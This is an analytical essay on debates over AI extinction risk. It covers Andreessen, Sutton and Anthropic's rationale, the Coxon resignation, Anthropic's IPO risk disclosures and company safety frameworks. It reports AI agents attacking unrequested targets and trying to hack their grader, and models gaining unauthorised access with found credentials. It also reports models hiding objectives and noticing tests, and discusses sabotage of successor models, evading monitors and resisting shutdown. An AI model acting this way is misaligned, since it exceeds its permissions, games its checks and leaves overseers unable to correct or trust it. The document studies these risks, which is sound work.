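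In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example is American banking reform after the 2008 crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks shaped the law and are now much larger.

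Andreessen says some "Baptists", his term for sincere believers in the danger, are also "bootleggers", who profit from the alarm, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to worry. He suspects that people who build AI while warning about it are boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin".

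Others have made parts of this argument. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. A House of Lords committee has also worried about capture. LeCun makes a broader claim. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI chiefs "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Yet he also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, such talk works against the interest he says the chiefs have. LeCun has an interest too, since AMI Labs needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end.

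Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings are sincere, and the evidence for this is good. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017 he was talking about persuading AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. People with no company to protect are worried too. Alexander cites the 2024 round of Grace and colleagues' survey, of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

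Andreessen grants that many of the people who believe the warnings are sincere. He says these believers, whom he calls Baptists, can even be right and still provide cover for somebody else's profits. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also accepts that people inside the laboratories mean what they say, but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to believe them. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people who build AI will decide how governments regulate it, which could happen whether or not they are honest.

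Whether a rule would shut out competitors depends on its design. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million a year for safety audits. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. That rule would help the large company, but one that applied only to developers above a high revenue threshold would not. The companies' conduct only partly fits Andreessen's theory that they want regulation as a barrier to rivals. Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing in 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A company that wanted such a barrier had a reason to support the bill.

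The motives of people who warn about AI don't help to estimate the risk. Alcohol ruined lives regardless of who profited from Prohibition. Andreessen himself says that questioning motives is not enough and that he must also answer the arguments. He answers the argument about extinction by claiming that AI has no goals, which is the weakest part of his essay.

### Sutton: a succession that may be good

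Sutton accepts much of the forecast that LeCun and Andreessen reject. In his 2025 interview with Patel he gave a four-step argument that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will succeed humanity as it now exists:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
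4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's fourth step contradicts LeCun, who says that the most intelligent do not end up in charge. LeCun's evidence is about people, who differ little in intelligence and need one another's cooperation. Sutton's claim looks stronger when the gap is large, since humans control the fate of every other ape. But people may be able to shape their successors, which the other apes could not do. The first step is also less secure than it looks, because countries have limited some dangerous technologies by treaty without a world government. The lack of one makes a halt difficult but does not rule it out. Patel accepted all four steps. The conclusion is fairly mild as stated, because a world run by enhanced humans would count as succession even if nobody had died.

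Sutton sees this as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, while designed minds could understand themselves and design better ones. He says people can choose to take pride in such minds as their offspring or to be horrified by them. He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, though *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports that he had called it an "unalloyed good" a few months earlier. In a later talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he said that people should embrace the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

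David Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, according to extracts from Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. He thought that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction would be OK.

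Patel replies to Sutton that calling AIs our children does not settle much. The Nazis were human, and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Someone who disliked the tsar in 1900 would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution would replace him. Parents don't plan every detail of a child's life, but they try to raise someone who is honest and refuses to do harm, and Patel thinks AI developers should aim for the same. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values, but he accepted that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. That condition is demanding, because eight billion people have not agreed to be replaced, and an AI that killed them would violate it.

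Sutton's politics follow from his distrust of control. NUS News quotes him as saying that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", and he fears that whoever holds such control will abuse it. He prefers cooperation among many people and machines with different goals, and the research institute he co-founded gives its results away. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also suggested that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. This is a serious point if such systems have feelings or interests, but if they have none, a universe that contained only them would be worse than one with people, because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

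Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, overlaps with Sutton's view, but it is a political movement, while Sutton's argument is about where history is going and how to feel about it. He thinks superintelligent agents will take several decades. E/acc began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". Its followers want faster technological progress with as little regulation as possible. Early e/acc texts describe life and intelligence as physical processes that spread by using more energy, and express no special loyalty to biological bodies. Some followers would therefore accept the end of humanity, while many just want fewer rules and expect people to benefit. Andreessen is in the second group. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also published in 2023, lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" but celebrates people's power to build a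 better world for themselves.

The evidence about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is second-hand. Elon Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports Musk as saying that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. By Musk's account, Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and Musk had an interest in repeating it because it explains why he helped to found OpenAI. The book *Life 3.0* gives a milder account, in which Page calls digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and says that restraining it would be wrong. Both accounts put Page close to Sutton,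 but only Musk's has him indifferent to human extinction.

### How likely, and how bad

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Price thought of AI researchers as either optimists or doomers until he met what he called a "third type of person", who asks what the big deal is. Separating the forecast from the value judgement makes this third position easier to understand. Someone can put the chance that AI replaces humanity at 90% and still give a p(doom) near zero, because "doom" means a catastrophe and they don't regard replacement as one. Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity" allows for such a view.

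| Person | How likely is it that AI takes over from people? | How bad would that be? |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | extremely unlikely | bad |
| Marc Andreessen | impossible, since AI has no goals | bad |
| Geoffrey Hinton | a serious possibility, usually 10–20% for extinction | catastrophic |
| Roman Yampolskiy | almost certain | catastrophic |
| Richard Sutton | inevitable in the long run, perhaps by enhanced humans | possibly good |
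| Larry Page (as others report) | the natural next step | acceptable or desirable |

The fourth combination, that a takeover is unlikely but would be fine, seems to have no prominent defender, perhaps because people who hold this view have no reason to write about it. Few people belong in the last two rows. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that the small number who want humanity to get out of the way "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

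Evidence could narrow the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton. If agents kept escaping from well-built sandboxes, LeCun would have to explain it, and if years passed without an escape, Hinton would have reason to lower his estimate of the risk. Such evidence would not reconcile Hinton and Sutton, because even if they agreed on every forecast, Hinton would still want governments to prevent the outcome that Sutton wants people to welcome.

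## Anthropic: warning of extinction while building the technology

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its staff talk about human extinction more openly than staff at any other leading AI company. Its founders left OpenAI to start a company more concerned with safety. They now build some of the most capable AI in the world, and they think this makes a disaster less likely. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the technology is and how rival companies and governments react to Anthropic.

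### What Amodei believes

Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on AI's dangers and wondering whether to be in the field at all. He is still very hopeful about its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two months earlier, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

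His much-quoted 25%, which he gave Axios in 2025, was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his range as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a much stronger claim. If one in five of the really bad outcomes were extinction, the 25% would imply only a 5% chance of extinction.

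In his November essay, Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models and on how societies govern them, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. His 25% must therefore be partly a forecast that people will choose badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because although Amodei lists things a careful developer can do, such as looking inside a model to see how it works, he doesn't show that they will be enough for a system more capable than the people checking it.

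His views on regulation have changed more than his views on the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), an essay from June 2026, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might in extreme cases "threaten humanity itself". But the company asked only for transparency, because nobody could say what form the risks would take and he feared that detailed laws would miss the important ones. He now wants binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers (cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block a model that failed. He adds that AI might later resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

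In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development considerably since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. LeCun thinks those agents did what people had asked them to do, but Amodei says they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to the task, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe by most definitions, though far less severe than extinction.

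### The argument for building anyway

Anthropic's case for existing is roughly that someone will build powerful AI whether or not it does, because several companies and countries can. Anthropic therefore thinks it is better to have a careful developer at the frontier, which does less harm than a careless one would in its place and gains influence over its rivals and the law. Amodei calls the intended effect a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers.

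If only Anthropic stopped, it is hard to deny that somebody else would build powerful AI. Had the company closed in 2023, OpenAI and Google would have carried on. The claim is weaker if all the leading companies stopped together, because only a few can afford to build a frontier model. Amodei now proposes that companies in democratic countries agree to limit how fast they develop AI, with help from governments where competition law might be an obstacle. Companies that can agree on such limits could conceivably also agree to stop.

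Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, because it would give up AI's benefits and could allow authoritarian states to build the technology first. The worry about authoritarian states also applies to a slowdown, though less strongly, since a country with a lead can slow down for a time and still be ahead. A larger lead allows a longer slowdown. Anthropic is itself in the race, and according to Quartz, Amodei also concedes in his January essay that AI is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down.

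Elon Musk says he helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google with AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. In both cases people decided that someone more careful had to take part, and each decision added a competitor to the race.

The claim that a careful developer does less harm rests partly on what safety research requires. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well those methods work as models grow. To study a model's inner workings or change its training, they need the model itself, so renting access to another company's model isn't enough.

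This is a reasonable case for having safety researchers at the frontier, but it is hard to reconcile with what Amodei says about 2023. He thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, Anthropic could not yet learn much of what it most needed to learn in its early years. Together, the two claims imply that people can learn to control dangerous AI only when it is already nearly dangerous, which leaves them little time.

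The usual objection to Anthropic is that another competitor speeds everyone up. Its staff took this seriously in 2023. They had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and did not release it until other companies' public models had nearly caught up. They also generally did not share research that would make models more capable. By 2026 Anthropic had stopped showing this restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that the company is winning the race, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

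To illustrate the stakes of this objection with invented figures, suppose that an extra competitor makes dangerous AI arrive three years sooner, leaving less time for safety research, and that a careful company halves the risk if it builds it first.

| Situation | Dangerous AI arrives in | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 10 years | 10% |
| It joins and gets there first | 7 years | 8% |
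| It joins and a rival gets there first | 7 years | 16% |

On these figures, the careful company makes the world safer only if it has more than a 75% chance of winning. If its conduct also improves its rivals' behaviour, so that the 16% falls to 12%, it needs only a 50% chance. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows why Anthropic's argument depends on the company having influence as well as good intentions. A careful developer that speeds up the race without changing anyone else's behaviour could easily do more harm than good.

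People disagree about how careful Anthropic is. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That figure understates the effort if safety research needs many people and few chips, but it is still a small share for a company that regards the problem as unsolved. Anthropic also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's call to slow down. The release was consistent with what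 he wrote, since he had not called for a halt to new models, but it did little to show what slowing down would involve.

Amodei's best example of influence on other companies concerns recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. This is plausible, but it is his own account. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, objected that the document never discussed whether other laboratories would take any notice of the company's safety work, and that it ignored the enormous incentives that founders, funders and employees would have to speed up.

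Anthropic's influence on the law is easier to see, since it supported the AI transparency laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He is also sceptical of the idea that outside evaluators should work inside each company with the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have the force of government behind them, whereas evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill, and perhaps hope for one of its very large salaries, would be more like the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, which would meet part of this objection but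 leave open who pays them.

The argument also has an exception. If Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, Amodei writes, "we would stop". The 2023 document made a similar promise. It described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially an unsolvable problem, and said that the company's job would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. It admitted that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and concluded that the company should assume it might be in the bad scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. That rule is sensible, but the people deciding whether the evidence is sufficient would be running a company that loses its business if they decide it isn't.

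### The resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* dates his posts to the evening of 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to TechSpot (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic only in July.

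"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. This is the argument for building the technology despite the danger, and he had stopped believing it. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives say so in private but use milder words with the press. He suggested that preventing this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

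Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the resignation post by Coxon, a recent recruit, that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. TechSpot adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about what might come from AI that improves itself.

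Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

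Marks's remark about seniority has more than one possible explanation. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models and about how well the safety work is going, in which case their concern should worry everyone else. But Anthropic also attracted people who were already afraid of AI, and those who joined earliest have had the most time to be promoted. Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues and did not cite a survey, so his remark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

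The three statements are also easy to conflate. Axios introduced them as a warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036. Only Hubinger gave a probability. Coxon and Marks said what could happen, which is consistent with a risk of 1% or 50%.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Axios reported that many readers saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to market the company through fear, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Trump called talk of a danger to humanity a hoax meant to help China. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how the company's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation to investors,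 and included a draft of such a description.

### What Anthropic told investors

The version of the warning that lawyers wrote for investors became public on 26 October, a month after journalists saw a leaked draft. Anthropic warns in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the conditions that most headlines left out. The warning applies if developers build and run such systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or give them a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic adds that this concern exists even "within our organization", which would have been hard to leave out after Hubinger's post.

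The document is a prospectus, part of the Form S-1 that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, before it first sells shares to the public. SEC rules require a section on the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor is substantially likely to consider it important. American courts weigh a possible event's probability against the size of its effect, so a very unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough, and the company does not have to state the probability.

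The State of AI argues that the prospectus gives the warning new weight. Talk of extinction had previously carried little risk for Anthropic and helped it to stand out, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But this liability mostly encourages companies to list more dangers, because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a serious danger that later causes losses, but have little to complain about if it mentions one that never materialises. Lawyers therefore tend to include anything that might matter, and a company could include extinction even if none of its managers thought it likely.

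The law did not dictate the wording, so it is still some evidence, though weak, of what Anthropic believes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, writes that no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes in its risk factors. If Mills is right, SpaceX's risk factors contain no comparable warning, even though SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and its head, Musk, has put the chance of annihilation at up to 20%. Anthropic's risk factors are also unusually long, at nearly 70,000 words against about 15,600 in the filing Meta made when it went public, though length is a poor measure of candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and thought Anthropic played down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones.

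Statements about what has already happened are more informative, because investors could prove them false if they were. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to avoid oversight. It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Models may also notice when they are being tested, which Anthropic calls a significant limit on its ability to judge their safety.

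Amodei has promised to stop if AI cannot be made safe. Anthropic would need good measurements to know when to stop, but it expects its measurements may get worse as its models improve.

In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue self-improving AI "very carefully, if at all". But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The two documents can be reconciled, because a company can want limits on the whole industry and still keep pace with its rivals until those limits exist. Anthropic's caution about self-improvement therefore depends heavily on governments, which have so far been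 slow to act.

Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which gives a rough idea of the scale of harm it has in mind. Investors still bought shares when the company went public on 19 November. This is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because investors who expect to die in that case have no reason to pay less for the shares on account of the risk.

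### The charge of marketing by fear

By then, many people suspected that raising the alarm was good for business. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 27 September carried by ABC News, some experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, just before midterm elections and their own share sales. On this account, Coxon had his own aims, but the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market.

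Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, and that armed forces are already using AI systems to kill people. Such talk could be a distraction even if every warning is sincere. But Anthropic's worst dispute with the US government concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its fear of extinction has not displaced all its other concerns.

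An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. The better reply is that Amodei had these worries before the company existed, so its marketing department is very unlikely to have invented them. He also rejects the advice, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He thinks people are worried because they see that the risks are real.

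Some of the staff made sacrifices or took risks to speak out. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies shortly before it sold shares. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and so risked less, but their statements would make odd advertising. A company trying to frighten people into buying its products would presumably say it knew how to make them safe, whereas Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Axios said its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside AI companies over several months and found them increasingly alarmed, although it admitted that outsiders cannot verify such vague warnings.

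The State of AI's account of Anthropic's reputation suggests that the company's warnings can be both sincere and profitable. They helped recruit Coxon, who joined because the company was known for safety, and he believed them strongly enough to leave. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* observes that such warnings also anger people who believe them, and that AI founders seem baffled by this anger.

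The July letter asking for tools to slow AI development is also hard to explain as one company's salesmanship, because more than 1,300 employees of rival companies had signed it by September. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission during cybersecurity tests. A company that pauses loses time against its rivals, so a pause is better evidence of real worry than an essay. But both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time, and OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August.

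Keeping a powerful model inside the company would not make it safe either. Claude already writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, according to the company's prospectus. A misaligned model could therefore tamper with the training of the next one even if it never reached a customer.

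## Company safety frameworks: fears rewritten as thresholds

Anthropic's plans for dealing with a model that tampers with its successor are part of its safety framework. A company safety framework is a developer's published plan for detecting and limiting severe risks from its own models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and later that month other developers promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. The research institute GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these documents became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The companies' decisions about which dangers to include therefore influenced what governments now ask of them.

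### From a plague to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a risk domain, such as biological and chemical weapons. It then describes a threat scenario, in which somebody with only basic technical training makes and releases a known pathogen. It uses this scenario to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what 2021 tools offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can make a biological weapon without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

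OpenAI then tests the model on each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release. It uses a version that almost never refuses, because real attackers may find a way past refusals. It treats the score as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get better results from a finished model. If the score is high enough, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies.

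A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards before release. These might include training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The required scores can be low. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) gives an example of a standard for safeguards against biological misuse. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when the questioner uses typical tricks to get round its training. A model could meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the trick questions. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models. One unsafe answer is far from enough to make a weapon, but a patient attacker would not need many attempts to get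 an unsafe answer.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's rule for such a model is to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI writes that specification, so it also decides when a halt can end. It has since released models under the Astra name.

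### How many deaths

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) use a similar procedure. Of these four developers, only OpenAI gives a general figure for severe harm in its main framework.

| Company | Version | Severe or catastrophic harm | Domains with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
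| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | "severe", with no figure | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects | chemical and biological weapons; cyber attack; loss of control |

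The closest Anthropic comes to giving a figure is in a footnote about new chemical and biological weapons, where it says it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, so this threshold is roughly a thousand times higher than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A cyber attack on hospitals that killed 60 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise deals with legal definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance documents.

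None of the four companies has a separate threshold for a model that could help cause human extinction, though Anthropic mentions existential threats in its definition and OpenAI associates its highest biological threshold with millions of deaths.

### Which fears get in

Meta (2025) set four criteria for including a risk in its original framework and has kept them almost unchanged. The risk must be "plausible", meaning that Meta can trace how it would happen and simulate at least part of it. The outcome must be "catastrophic". It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost without this kind of AI. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", so that once it happens, people feel the effects immediately or have no feasible way to repair them.

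The gradual loss of people's jobs and influence to AI could well be catastrophic, and it would be new. But people would not feel it all at once, and for years governments could still do something about it, for example by taxing the owners of AI. It might eventually become impossible to remedy, but by then a framework would be no use.

Meta accepts that gradual harms may not meet its criteria, and says it deals with them through other processes. This is reasonable in a document for deciding whether to release a particular model, because no single release would cause such harm. But for the same reason, Meta would never find that it had to stop a particular release to prevent gradual harm.

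OpenAI adopted similar criteria, partly from Meta, and added that a risk must be "measurable". In the same revision it stopped tracking persuasion, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used released models. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. OpenAI brought persuasion back in its framework for regulators, which it wrote partly to comply with the EU's code of practice. The law seems to have prompted this more than any new evidence about persuasion. OpenAI is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk.

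The companies also differ on nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind includes them, while OpenAI has moved them to a list of subjects for research. OpenAI argues that a weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the danger fully without classified information. Meta also thinks that the main obstacle is access to materials, which expert advice from AI could not remove.

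### Testing for loss of control

Developers cannot test whether a model will cause human extinction, so they look for abilities it would need first. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, explains this approach most clearly. It added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, but it does not list the disasters that might follow, because it thinks many of them are impossible to foresee. It concentrates on whether people can still do what they can now, which is evaluate a model before using it and monitor it afterwards. Many routes to disaster would require one of these to fail. Meta assumes that if people lost control permanently, catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize", since no AI system would always perform as intended.

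One of Meta's tests gives a model a main task and a conflicting side task, then checks whether the model can do the side task without doing noticeably worse on the main one. If it can, Meta tests whether it can also hide the side task from a monitor. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight so well that the company "cannot rule out" that they could significantly undermine human control.

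Anthropic considers whether a widely trusted system could use sabotage to permanently raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects this to become possible first inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. OpenAI puts most of these risks on its research list, including models that resist shutdown, copy themselves or deliberately do badly on safety tests. It thinks its scenarios for these risks are not yet developed enough to justify thresholds.

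All four companies do have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they measure it differently.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical) | a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |
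| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress "substantially" faster than in the past; at a higher level, it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| Meta | AI can do the research of a senior engineer, or models master new benchmarks in several fields within six months |

If automation tripled the speed of progress, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold. Under the definition Anthropic revised in July 2026, AI would not cross the threshold if other sources of progress ran out and AI only kept the overall pace the same, even if progress would have been far slower without it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two months after the revision, Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because AI was already speeding up its own development. That speedup would not necessarily have crossed Anthropic's threshold.

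Companies defend measurable precursors by saying that staff need to know when to act. Meta says its criteria make the framework practical and let it base decisions on evidence. This defence is convincing where the disaster really requires the ability being measured. If a model cannot evade its monitors, it cannot take over by evading them, and a company can learn this without knowing what the takeover would look like.

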